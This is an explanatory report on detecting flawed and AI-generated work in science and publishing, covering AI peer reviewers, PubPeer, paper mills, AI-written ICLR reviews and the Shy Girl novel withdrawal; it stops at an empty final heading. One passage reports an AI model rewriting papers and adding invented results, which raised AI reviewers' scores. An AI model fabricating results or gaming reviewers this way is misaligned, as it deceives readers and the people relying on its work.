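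OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in stages, covering its main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it, without giving a score or recommending a decision. All the reviews together took less than a day, and each cost under a dollar.

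Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses. They rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones, on a five-point scale, for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain mistakes. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, 49% said it missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

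Opinions do not measure how well the system detects errors, so the team also built a benchmark. They had an AI model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. A review from a single request caught 43% of the errors, and the full system caught 64%. The full system did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%), which includes a paper's relation to earlier work.

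Organising the same kind of model better produced a real gain, but the benchmark has limits. No human reviewers took the test. Scoring gives credit for every planted error caught and doesn't penalise false complaints, so a reviewer who objected to everything would do well. The errors were also in the manuscripts, where a reader has a chance of seeing them.

AI reviewers seem to make false complaints often. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four AI models to review 200 papers from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Three-quarters of the 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection, but the share ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. When Hamroun planted a flaw in each paper, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Some of the harsh verdicts may be right, since published papers can have real faults, but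 models that disagree this much cannot all be well calibrated.

AI reviewers can also be too generous. One gave the FARS papers an average of 5.00, while human experts, who also had the files, gave the papers they reviewed an average of 3.23. The AI reviewer that Lu and colleagues built matched human reviewers on one overall measure of accuracy, but it would have accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025. When two human committees judged the same papers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment, one accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected.

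Newer models may write better reviews than most people. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. AI reviewers can also be fooled, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Even an AI reviewer that the text cannot fool will usually have no more access than a human reviewer to what happened in the experiment, because both work from the same manuscript.

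### What reading can catch

A careful reader, human or AI, can catch a claim that the paper's figures contradict, a missing comparison, a faulty proof or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. Reading alone cannot expose an invented result that agrees with the rest of the paper. A reader usually needs the code and the logs to find out that a program did something other than the text describes, that training data leaked into the test, or that the authors left out unfavourable runs.

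Editors, unlike later readers, can insist on seeing these files. A dishonest author could have AI fabricate them, but the fabricated files would have to be consistent with each other and with the paper, and someone could rerun the code. FARS was easy to audit partly because its designers made it save every step as it worked. Most human authors do not keep such complete records, so demanding them would also burden honest researchers.

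Reviewers of formulaic health studies lack a list of every question the researchers tested on the data. Suchak and colleagues recommend that data providers give each user an account number that publications would have to cite. Spick and colleagues recommend that researchers register their analyses in advance, which would let a reviewer compare the published question with the original plan. Controlling access alone may achieve less. The Chinese ageing survey CHARLS already requires an application, and the number of papers using it nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. UK Biobank, also among the nine sources, requires one too, although the papers in question typically used its genetic summaries, which anyone can download.

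## Public criticism of research: PubPeer and the open reviews of ICLR 2026

Readers of a published journal paper can look for problems the reviewers missed. They can write to the editor about a problem and wait for an answer, and since 2012 they have also been able to post it publicly on PubPeer.

### How PubPeer works

A commenter on PubPeer looks up a paper by its DOI or a similar identifier and describes the problem. Under the rules in PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions*, comments must rest on facts that other readers can check, usually the contents of the paper. What a friend saw in the authors' laboratory does not qualify. PubPeer also forbids allegations of misconduct. An older PubPeer guide explains that readers can verify what an image looks like but not what a researcher intended, and that the site or the commenter might have to prove that intention in court. A commenter may therefore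 write that part of an image has a different background from the rest, but not that the authors pasted it in.

Most PubPeer commenters can stay anonymous. *PubPeer a website to comment on scientific papers* (2019), a post on image sleuth Elisabeth Bik's blog, Science Integrity Digest, explains that the site gives them the names of plants, animals or microbes as pseudonyms. After winning a legal battle over commenters' identities, PubPeer stopped recording their internet addresses so that it would have none to hand over in a future case.

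Moderators read anonymous comments before they appear, which can take up to a week. They check whether a comment is factual and documented but do not review the science. They usually reject the output of automatic image analysis, including error level analysis, because they find that people almost never interpret it correctly. That rule would probably have kept out the purported analysis of the New York Times photograph from Tehran.

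PubPeer automatically alerts a paper's authors to comments, and they can reply from a verified account. It normally keeps the whole thread online even if the reply is convincing or the journal issues a correction, so a mistaken criticism can stay attached to a paper permanently, with the rebuttal below it.

PubPeer cannot retract a paper or put a warning on the journal's page. Journals decide how to respond. At one step in Rockefeller University Press' *PubPeer workflow*, staff ask the author to submit a correction. If the author refuses, the staff wait for an editor to decide what happens next.

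### Three cases involving AI

On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article with a picture of a rat that had enormous genitals. According to Gizmodo, the authors had disclosed that they made the figures with the image generator Midjourney. But they presented the figures as scientific illustrations, and the anatomy and labels were nonsense. The picture soon spread on X, and the journal retracted the article on 16 February.

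Readers could see that review had failed, but not at which step. Bik wrote at the time, in Science Integrity Digest's *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis*, that the editor and both reviewers appeared not to have looked at the figures. The publisher later said that one reviewer had objected to them, but the journal published the article anyway.

The second case involved a smaller change to a real photograph. On 18 April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published a picture of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had been exposed to a forest fire, with a measuring tape at the top to show their size. According to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026), a PubPeer commenter soon noticed that the tape seemed to start at 30 or 40 and that the numbers after it were out of order. The authors replied that they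 had used AI to straighten a crooked ruler and had changed nothing else. NEJM retracted the item 11 days after publication.

One reader thought this was an honest mistake and that a correction with the original photograph would have been more proportionate. Others also doubted the casts. The authors said they had sent the raw images to NEJM but declined to give the original to the technology site behind Futurism's *Not Following the Rulers*. The public could spot the bad ruler but not check the rest of the picture. The journal did not immediately answer Retraction Watch's questions.

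Xiangdong Mu, one of the authors, said that it would have been very easy to fix the numbers with AI too. He offered this as evidence of good faith, but it also shows how much the discovery depended on a careless edit, since the commenter would have had little to point to if the numbers had run in order.

In the third case, invited reviewers caught the problem before the public could. In late 2025 a neuroscientist in Germany reviewed a manuscript for the journal *Brain Topography* that claimed to model a thin layer of grey matter in the brain. The figures made little sense, the listed computer functions were irrelevant, and the discussion did not address the results. A colleague with expertise in brain imaging confirmed that the public scans the author had supposedly used were too coarse to show the layer. The neuroscientist recommended rejection.

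A few weeks later *Scientific Reports* invited that colleague to review the same paper. The author had replaced the irrelevant functions with others but kept the results and images. At the end of November *Neuroinformatics* sent the colleague another manuscript by the same author, with similar abstract shapes. Retraction Watch's *Technobabble papers by professor and editor under scrutiny* reports that the colleague then looked the author up online. The author had published 25 papers in 2025, and Clarivate's journal index, Web of Science, credited him with nearly 650 peer reviews that year. The two reviewers suspected reckless use of generative AI.

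The author disputes these allegations. He says that he uses AI only to edit his prose, that some of the papers had been under way for years, and that a team helps him review. Springer Nature, which publishes all three journals, was still investigating when Retraction Watch reported the case. The evidence that the manuscripts lacked substance is stronger than the evidence about how he wrote them. One of the published papers claimed to use an outside mathematician's method, and that mathematician also found the paper superficial and impossible to reproduce.

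In the first review, an expert recognised a bad paper and advised against it, but her advice went to one journal, and nothing in the process seems to have warned the next. The reviewers connected the submissions because they shared an office. If they had worked in different cities, each would have seen a single weak manuscript. *Neuroinformatics* says it had developed its own concerns at about the same time, but it had already published three of the author's papers that year.

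### From the first flag to a retraction

The rat and the ruler give a flattering picture of how fast journals respond. Some complaints that had nothing to do with AI took far longer:

| Case | First known flag | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat figure | Posts on X, by 15 February 2024 | Retraction, 16 February 2024 | About a day |
| NEJM ruler | PubPeer, soon after 18 April 2026 | Retraction, 29 April 2026 | At most 11 days |
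| Eight neuroscience papers | Emails to the journal from January 2023 | Retractions, May 2024 | 16 months |
| Computing conference papers | Report to the publisher, October 2022 | Publisher's findings, by October 2025 | 3 years |
| Paper in *Cell* | PubPeer, by March 2021 | Retraction, October 2024 | 3 years 7 months |

The neuroscience cases come from Retraction Watch's *Neuroscience journal retracts eight articles for image distortion* (2024) and the last from Retraction Watch's *Cambridge researcher pulls Cell paper five years after Nature, Science retractions* (2024). Five cases picked by journalists are not a representative sample of retractions. In the quick retractions, the fault was visible to anyone and the authors admitted to using AI, so the journals had little left to establish. The slower *Cell* retraction needed a university investigation. A fabricated result with no visible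 flaw would probably need one too if its authors denied wrongdoing.

Many papers flagged on PubPeer have not been retracted. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, obtained PubPeer's comments up to the end of January 2024. *PLOS ONE* had 2,241 articles with comments and 702 retracted articles, so at most 31% of the articles with comments had been retracted. Not every article with a comment should be retracted, and this count leaves out corrections, but very few PubPeer comments are positive. Among papers in which commenters suspected duplicated images, a more serious complaint, 34.1% had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025). Journals had acted on an even smaller share of the papers with invented references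 in the *Lancet* audit, though probably nobody had told them about most of those.

When correction comes late, flawed papers can influence patents, medical care and policy in the meantime. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them.

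### Paper mills grow faster than retractions

Richardson and colleagues also compared the growth of paper mills with the growth of the measures against them. They combined lists of suspected paper-mill products that experts had compiled, 32,786 articles in all, and counted how many appeared each year. They did the same for retracted articles, articles with PubPeer comments, and the scientific literature as a whole:

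| Articles per year | Doubling time | Growth over six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
| All articles | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

If paper-mill output doubles every *a* years and retractions every *b* years, the ratio between them doubles every

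1 / (1/a − 1/b) = 1 / (1/1.5 − 1/3.3) ≈ 2.75 years.

Suspected paper-mill products already outnumbered retractions. Journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%) of the 29,956 suspected products that the researchers could match to a large index of publications. Extrapolating from the trends, the researchers estimated that journals would ever retract only about 25% of suspected products.

These estimates depend on which papers sleuths happened to examine. A field that attracts more attention will seem to have more fraud, and a rise in detection can look like a rise in cheating, as the researchers acknowledge. The lead author adds in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) that there is no standard definition of a paper mill. The growth rates are based mainly on papers published up to 2020, so chatbots did not cause them. Chatbots may have made matters worse since then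 by making fraudulent papers cheaper to produce, as Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable*, though he expects AI to help with detection too.

Nobody knows how many paper-mill products the sleuths have missed. Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times that the papers in the study came to light only through independent sleuths. The research team estimated that the true number of paper-mill products might be 100 times greater, which would be more than three million. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites a much lower figure, more than 400,000 over 20 years. The sleuths would have found about 1% of the total on the first estimate and about 8% on the second.

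The study also gives a reason not to assume that journals are always honest, since some editors seem to have helped bad papers get published. The researchers flagged 45 editors at *PLOS ONE* who had handled more articles that were later retracted than chance would explain. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of them had also written articles that the journal retracted. These statistics cannot show what any one editor knew. Outsiders could notice the pattern only because *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article. PLOS says that it has since strengthened its screening of papers, authors and editors, and that other publishers have the same problem.

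### Bioengineered

Publishers can act on far more papers at once than any PubPeer commenter can. Richardson and colleagues found that most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten, each from a single journal. Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles from its Hindawi journals and closed 19 of the journals over two years.

The journal *Bioengineered*, published by Taylor & Francis, shows how long such action can take. The publisher itself noticed signs of trouble that readers never see. In early 2021, according to its interview *Dealing with the perils of "paper mills"*, submissions rose sharply and several authors asked to change the list of authors on papers already under review or accepted. By May 2025 the journal had retracted 86 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025).

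René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, then led a group of outside sleuths who examined about 900 of the journal's articles. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that they found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter of them, which would be about 225 papers. In a March 2025 preprint, the group wrote that the publisher had apparently stopped the flow of new paper-mill submissions but that a backlog of contaminated articles remained.

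Web of Science removed the journal from its index the next month. In July the publisher suspended submissions to concentrate on the investigation, and it put an "under investigation" notice on more than 1,000 articles. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026, more than five years after the first internal alarm.

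Most readers of the suspect papers had no warning between the alarm and the retractions. The notices on 1,000 articles were the quickest large-scale measure, because a notice can be issued on reasonable doubt, without the finding about each paper that a retraction needs. The publisher could probably have used notices years earlier. They would also have cast suspicion on honest authors, and there may have been many, if Aquarius's proportion is a fair guide.

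### The dispute over sleuths

PubPeer's critics object most often to anonymity, because it lets people attack competitors without revealing a conflict of interest. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who has criticised papers there under his own name, has praised PubPeer for exposing questionable research. But according to Discover's *PubPeer and Anonymity in Science*, he argued that online anonymity too often debases communication. He wanted signed comments to become the norm. The biologist Daniel Bolnick, quoted in the blog post *A cloud hangs over the paper in question*, wanted journals to respond to substantial concerns on PubPeer but warned that repeated minor complaints against one author can amount to harassment.

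PubPeer's organisers answered that in their experience such abuse was rare, and that anonymity made discussion much easier with little effect on its quality. They admit that they cannot judge a commenter's motives, but say that readers can judge the comment, and that if it is correct and useful, its author hardly matters. This is a good answer when a comment points out two identical images in a published figure. It works less well for criticism that only a few specialists can assess, because other readers may rely on the commenter's reputation, and an anonymous commenter has none.

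Authors can misuse anonymity as well. The blog For Better Science (2015) reported that it had seen authors defend their own papers under false names, and that PubPeer deleted only some of the comments. Charles Piller, an investigative journalist who uses PubPeer as a source, advises treating its anonymous posts, like those anywhere else, as leads that need confirming.

In November 2025 a pharmaceutical journal published a paper that accused PubPeer of being open to "misuse" and "hyper-skepticism". Five of the paper's 17 references did not appear to exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One was an article credited to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch who sits on the board of the foundation behind PubPeer. These references gave readers reason to doubt the paper's evidence, though they do not refute its complaint about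 PubPeer.

Other critics call sleuths vigilantes. An article that Retraction Watch (2026) listed in a weekly digest in May attributed that comparison to the absence of formal accountability structures. The comparison has some merit when a public post damages someone's career before any inquiry, but sleuths who follow PubPeer's rules do not decide guilt or impose punishment as vigilantes do. Richardson and colleagues, who describe sleuths as courageous and isolated, propose that separate bodies without conflicts of interest detect fraud, investigate it and impose penalties, so that volunteers no longer carry the risk.

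That risk can be considerable. In October 2022 Solal Pirelli, a Swiss software engineer, reported anomalies in conference proceedings to their publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Some papers cited the same computer scientist, who had chaired most of the conferences, more than 100 times each. Pirelli heard nothing, and in January 2023 he published his findings on his blog. The computer scientist filed a criminal complaint. In June 2025 a court in Lausanne convicted Pirelli of defamation because his post went beyond criticising the quality of the work and clearly alleged scientific fraud.

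Four months later ACM told Pirelli that it had found "clear and convincing evidence" of repeated violations of its policies. It retracted 38 papers. An appeals court overturned the conviction in January 2026, relying on ACM's findings, and ordered the plaintiff to pay about 27,000 Swiss francs towards Pirelli's legal costs, according to Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs* (2026). When the court released its full reasons on 1 May, the plaintiff still had 30 days to appeal to Switzerland's highest court.

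Pirelli says that he told the truth and that truth is the defence against defamation. But it took an investigation by the publisher, ACM, to convince a court that he had, and ACM finished only after the first court had convicted him. A slow publisher therefore leaves bad papers uncorrected and the person who reported them without a defence. The case also shows why PubPeer bans the word "fraud", since Pirelli spent more than two years in court over an accusation that was right.

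### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

People use PubPeer to comment on papers. The AI conference ICLR also makes its peer reviews and the authors' replies public, so readers can scrutinise institutional review itself, including whether a person wrote the reviews.

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use AI, but a review written entirely by AI could still mislead authors who took it for an expert's own judgement. The AI-detection company Pangram Labs ran its software on all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers, classed 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated, and published its verdicts online.

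A separate detector gives some support to that figure. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and AI imitations of them, then applied it to later years. Of about 1,900 ICLR reviews a year, it classed 0.1% as AI-generated in 2022, none in 2023, 7.3% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, the share reached 12.3% in 2025. Reviewers wrote the 2022 and 2023 ICLR reviews before ChatGPT existed, so the few flags there are almost certainly errors, which puts the false positive rate on those older reviews close to zero. The detection rate is less certain because all the AI examples came from one model with one prompt, and reviewers may use others.

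AI reviews seem to have been less useful to the conference than human reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) examined the 8,015 papers that had both. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. However, the people making the decisions had read the reviews and may have discounted those that looked automated.

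Rewriting a paper with AI can also raise the scores it gets from AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 60 papers using an earlier AI review as a guide, with no new research, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Most of the changes were stylistic, but the model added a section of invented results to one paper. An author who asked a chatbot to improve a manuscript could submit fabricated data without having asked for any, and an AI reviewer might give the paper a higher score because of it.

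### The 58 accusations

Some authors complained in public. Baumann and colleagues searched all 159,775 comments that authors had posted on ICLR 2026 papers, first by keyword and then with an AI model, and checked each candidate by hand. They found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram's software had classed the 58 reviews as follows:

| Pangram's verdict | Accused reviews | Share |
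|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 50 | 86.2% |
| Something in between | 6 | 10.3% |
| Fully human-written | 2 | 3.4% |

Figures like these are rare because nobody can list every accusation on X or Reddit, and the accused account seldom reveals whether the accusation was right. ICLR's comments form a complete public record, and Pangram's detector had classified every review. If its classifications are right, between 3% and 14% of the accusations were false, depending on whether AI-assisted reviews count as AI-generated. With only 58 cases, the sampling uncertainty on the lower figure runs from about 1% to 12%.

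ICLR authors accused one in 318 of the reviews that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated and one in about 7,500 of the others, so an AI review was roughly 24 times as likely to attract an accusation. In the group-chat experiment described earlier, people labelled AI teammates as AI hardly more often than human ones. But those participants had to judge everybody, while an ICLR author could stay silent unless the evidence seemed strong. Authors also know their own papers and read the reviews of them closely. The accusations that matched Pangram's classification often cited something concrete, such as a nonexistent reference, while the others were vague. In one of the matching cases, the reviewer admitted to using ChatGPT.

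Still, Pangram's verdict is also only an estimate of who wrote the review. Stiff, formulaic human writing could lead both an author and the software to label a review AI-generated, and the table would then count a false accusation as correct. Some authors may also have looked up Pangram's verdict before complaining, in which case their agreement with it is not independent evidence. Baumann and colleagues used the accusations to test the detector, and the same comparison cannot also validate the accusations. The invented references and the reviewer's admission are better evidence because they do not depend on the software.

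Authors publicly alleged that a review was AI-generated for only 50 of the 15,899 reviews (0.3%) that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. Some may have complained privately to the organisers, or kept quiet because an offended reviewer could lower their score. Others may not have minded, or may have had no evidence. The most common stock phrase in the AI-generated reviews appeared in only 0.8% of a sample of 2,000, so an author with four reviews to read was unlikely to recognise a template.

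ICML, another large AI conference, prepared a check for its 2026 round. It let some reviewers use AI for limited tasks and had others agree not to use it at all. It watermarked the PDFs of submissions so that any review written by AI from the file would contain a trace. The organisers concluded that about 1% of all reviews broke the no-AI agreement, and rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of submissions. Authors could not have run this check, because only the conference controlled the files that reviewers received. The watermark would miss a reviewer who retyped the main points into a chatbot.

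## Shy Girl: a novel withdrawn after readers suspected AI

Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after readers suspected that AI had written it. They argued mainly from its prose because a novel, unlike a scientific paper, has no references or data that an editor could check. Nobody has publicly established how much of the text AI wrote, or who used it.

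### From the first suspicion to the withdrawal

Ballard published the book herself in February 2025, and it rose to the top of Amazon's horror chart that spring. Dorn (2026), in *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI*, quotes a Reddit user who in May was confused by the book's formatting. The user first thought it might be deliberate, to show the heroine losing her mind, then wondered whether AI had written the whole book. An editor at Wildfire, a British imprint of Hachette, bought the novel, perhaps without having seen the complaint, and Wildfire published it in November.

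In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor set out the case against the novel in a long post. Landymore's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* also describes a YouTube video in which a reviewer spent nearly three hours on the evidence. The video had more than 1.2 million views by March. Max Spero is the chief executive of Pangram, whose software classified the ICLR reviews. He tested the novel's full text and posted on X that 78% of it was AI-generated.

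Hachette said nothing publicly as complaints grew, according to Alexandra Alter's New York Times report, which Really Duck Soup's *AI Is Writing Fiction* (2026) reproduces in part. The Times then took its own evidence to the company. On 19 March Hachette told the newspaper it was cancelling the American edition, due that spring, and would stop selling the British one.

| Event | Date | Time since the May complaint |
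|---|---|---|
| Ballard self-publishes the novel | February 2025 | 3 months earlier |
| A Reddit user suspects AI | May 2025 | – |
| Wildfire publishes the UK edition | November 2025 | 6 months |
| Long Reddit post, YouTube video and Pangram's result | January 2026 | 8 months |
| Hachette withdraws the book | 19 March 2026 | 10 months |

The British edition was on sale for about four months and sold 1,800 print copies. For roughly the last two of those months, Hachette could have read a detailed public case against the book. Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, dates the self-described editor's post to mid-2025, which would mean a longer delay before the withdrawal, but Landymore puts it in January, as does Cavender, in *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*.

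The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* says that Hachette announced its decision to cancel on the day the Times approached it, while The Washington Times (2026) says that the decision came a day later. Hachette told the Wall Street Journal that its American and British imprints had conducted a "lengthy investigation in recent weeks". According to Somers (2026), in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, it also said that Orbit, the American imprint, had decided to cancel before the Times article appeared. Orbit could still have made that decision after the reporter called. An investigation may well have been under way already, and the newspaper's questions may have determined when it ended.

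Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant quoted by Publishers Weekly, found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had known about the online discussions, since publishers buy self-published books largely because people are talking about them online. He may be right, although an editor who follows sales rankings and enthusiastic videos could have missed a complaint on Reddit in May. The complaints would have been much harder to miss by late January.

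### What the readers noticed

Readers pointed to repeated words, odd metaphors and a monotonous sentence pattern. The word "sharp" appears more than 180 times, according to Dorn, and describes laughter, a voice, a shower, shame and guilt. The self-described editor objected that almost every noun had an adjective, most actions came with a simile and descriptions came in threes. Cavender singles out a pair of socks whose frills are "a whisper of innocence". Some readers also accused Ballard of using AI to answer a written interview.

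Some of this evidence is easy to check, since anyone with a copy can count how often a word appears. Assuming the novel has 80,000 words, "sharp" appears about once every 440 words, or every page and a half. That is strikingly often, but the count doesn't show whether the repetition came from Ballard, a chatbot or someone who edited the book. A better test would compare the count with those in similar novels from before 2022, when chatbots were not yet in common use.

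The Times ran passages through several detection tools and reported gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. These features overlap heavily with those readers had already listed, so they add less than an independent finding would.

### Why style cannot prove who wrote a book

Language models learned to write from human prose, and people who write lurid horror also use similes, adjectives and groups of three. Dorn argues that the novel's genre, "femgore", had become so dependent on borrowed plots and images that AI could easily imitate it. If so, a novel that a person wrote to fit the genre could also resemble AI writing.

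A long list of suspicious features can look more conclusive than it is, because the features tend to occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four features appears in 20% of human-written horror novels. If the features were independent, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of those novels would have all four. But if one florid style produces all four, the share could be close to 20%. Readers who treat each feature as separate evidence may therefore greatly underestimate how many human-written novels have all of them.

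Pangram's 78% is an estimate of how much of the text AI produced, not the probability that Ballard used AI. Spero said he was very confident that the book was "largely A.I. generated, or very heavily A.I. assisted", and the difference between the two matters a good deal to a novelist's reputation. The blogger Audrey Hinson later found that Pangram had tested a copy from a piracy site, so the text it analysed may not have matched the published book exactly. Even a perfect detector, given an exact copy, could have shown only that AI had produced the sentences, not who put them in the book.

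### Ballard's denial

Ballard denies using AI. When the YouTube video appeared, she said she had written the book entirely herself and that an associate had then done much of the editing and formatting, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves after accusations*. In March she told the Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published edition had used AI. She said her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do" and that she couldn't explain further because she was pursuing legal action.

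Ballard's account is compatible with the readers' evidence and with Pangram's result. An editor who pasted each chapter into a chatbot and asked it to improve the prose could easily have produced the similes and the groups of three. If the 78% figure is about right, it is harder to understand how an author could read the result without noticing that most of the sentences had changed. But an author reading proofs for the first time, tired of the book, might skim them. The best evidence would be the draft that Ballard gave the acquaintance. If it lacked the suspicious passages, her account would be much stronger.

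If her account is true, she was not personally dishonest, but the publisher still had a problem. American copyright law protects only human expression, so Hachette might have been unable to stop others from copying much of the book, whoever had used the chatbot. Copyright probably doesn't fully explain the withdrawal, though, because Hachette also withdrew the British edition, and Wall points out that British law can protect computer-generated works.

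Hachette called its review thorough and lengthy, and said that it values human creativity and requires authors to attest that their work is original. It did not publish a finding, a method or any evidence, so The A.V. Club went too far in reporting that the company had concluded that large portions of the novel were AI-generated. Wall notes that readers may take the withdrawal as confirmation of guilt when it may reflect only doubt. The Authors Guild asks what evidence the Times brought to Hachette, which the public also doesn't know.

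### What a publisher checks

A first novel usually passes several readers before a publisher buys it. The author sends it to literary agents, most of whom decline. An agent who accepts it helps revise it, often through several rounds, and then offers it to editors. After the sale, copy editors check the manuscript for spelling, grammar and accuracy. None of these people is specifically looking for AI, but an agent who works through drafts with an author sees how the text develops and whether the author can explain it. Dorn spoke to two agents who had noticed more AI-written submissions, and one said he saw no point in representing such work.

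Wildfire bought *Shy Girl* directly from Ballard, without an agent, and the book's position at the top of the horror chart served in place of an agent's recommendation. Dorn describes such deals as accepted now but still fairly rare, and an agent told her that colleagues were scanning the subscription service Kindle Unlimited for promising books. Publishers have also laid off many of the managing editors and copy editors who might have objected, and they increasingly expect agencies to deliver nearly finished books. A novel that arrives without an agent can therefore miss the developmental editing that publishers once did themselves.

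Publishers otherwise rely on authors' declarations. Alter reports that many contracts don't mention AI and instead require the work to be "original", which many people in the industry now take to exclude AI-generated text. Hachette also asks authors to disclose any use of AI. Hachette Book Group's *Author AI FAQ* (2025) separates "operational" uses of AI from "creative" ones and says the line can be difficult to draw. An author who asked a chatbot for a plot twist or had it polish a draft might sincerely sign a declaration that another author who did the same would refuse to sign. A declaration also can't reveal AI text that the author doesn't know about, which is what Ballard says happened.

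### What has changed since

The Authors Guild has added a clause to its model contracts that requires authors to disclose AI-generated text and allows no more than a minimal amount. The version quoted by Kill Zone (2026), a blog for thriller writers, offers "de minimis" or 5% as the limit. In an 80,000-word novel, 5% would be 4,000 words, about the length of a chapter. Another new clause bars publishers from using AI to edit a manuscript substantively. Publishers can adopt any or none of these clauses, according to the Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*.

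A disclosure clause gives both sides a clearer rule, but to enforce the 5% limit against an author who denies using AI, a publisher still has to measure the share of AI text. Academic publishers ask for more detail earlier. Elsevier's *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content* tells authors to submit a separate statement on AI with the manuscript. UCL Press' *AI policy for book authors* requires textbook authors to declare in the proposal how they plan to use AI, and to complete a form when they deliver the book. A trade publisher that buys a finished novel is too late to ask for a plan but can ask for the drafts.

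Penguin Random House told Publishers Weekly that it trains editors to discuss AI with authors. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, told KERA (*SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million after allegations*, 2026) that she expects publishers to combine software, human judgement and closer relationships with authors. She said she had not yet seen a process that everyone would accept.

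### Jerry Falade's cancelled contract

The next prominent case ended before publication. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, sold a crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, to Minotaur Books after an auction involving 13 other publishers. He lost the deal, reportedly worth more than $2 million, in July 2026. His agent, Marc Gerald, told The Bookseller that another editor had raised concerns during the submission process and that Falade had then given conflicting answers about his use of AI. Falade says he is innocent.

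It is unclear what part detection software played. The OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, says detection tools raised the suspicion, but the entry's summary is AI-generated and misspells Falade's name. Falade feared that someone had put his book through faulty software, but his agent denied this.

If AI did write part of the novel, the check worked well, since no reader bought a copy, but if it did not, an honest writer lost a life-changing sum. Conflicting answers are better evidence of AI use than a fondness for similes, but an author can contradict himself because he isn't sure what counts as using AI. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) describes it as possible, even likely, that Falade is telling the truth, and concludes that authors now have to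 prove their innocence. "Likely" seems too generous given what the public knows, but the point about the burden of proof is fair.

### When readers take the author's side

An accusation can also start with an academic. In the summer of 2026 Tuhin Chakrabarty, a professor, posted a study suggesting that AI had written part of *Daggermouth*, a bestselling dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe. According to *AI book witch hunt* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), he relied on Pangram's software and on rare expressions in the text. The Atlantic's headline about the study suggested the book might be the first bestseller partly written by a chatbot. Wolfe and her publisher denied the accusation, and users of BookTok, TikTok's book community, defended her.

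Wolfe and Ballard both denied accusations of using AI that rested largely on style and on the same company's detector. Wolfe's book stayed on sale, while Ballard's *Shy Girl* was withdrawn. The evidence against *Shy Girl* may have been stronger, but Wolfe also had a large, loyal readership and a publisher willing to back her in public, neither of which shows how she wrote her book.

### Cases with a decision

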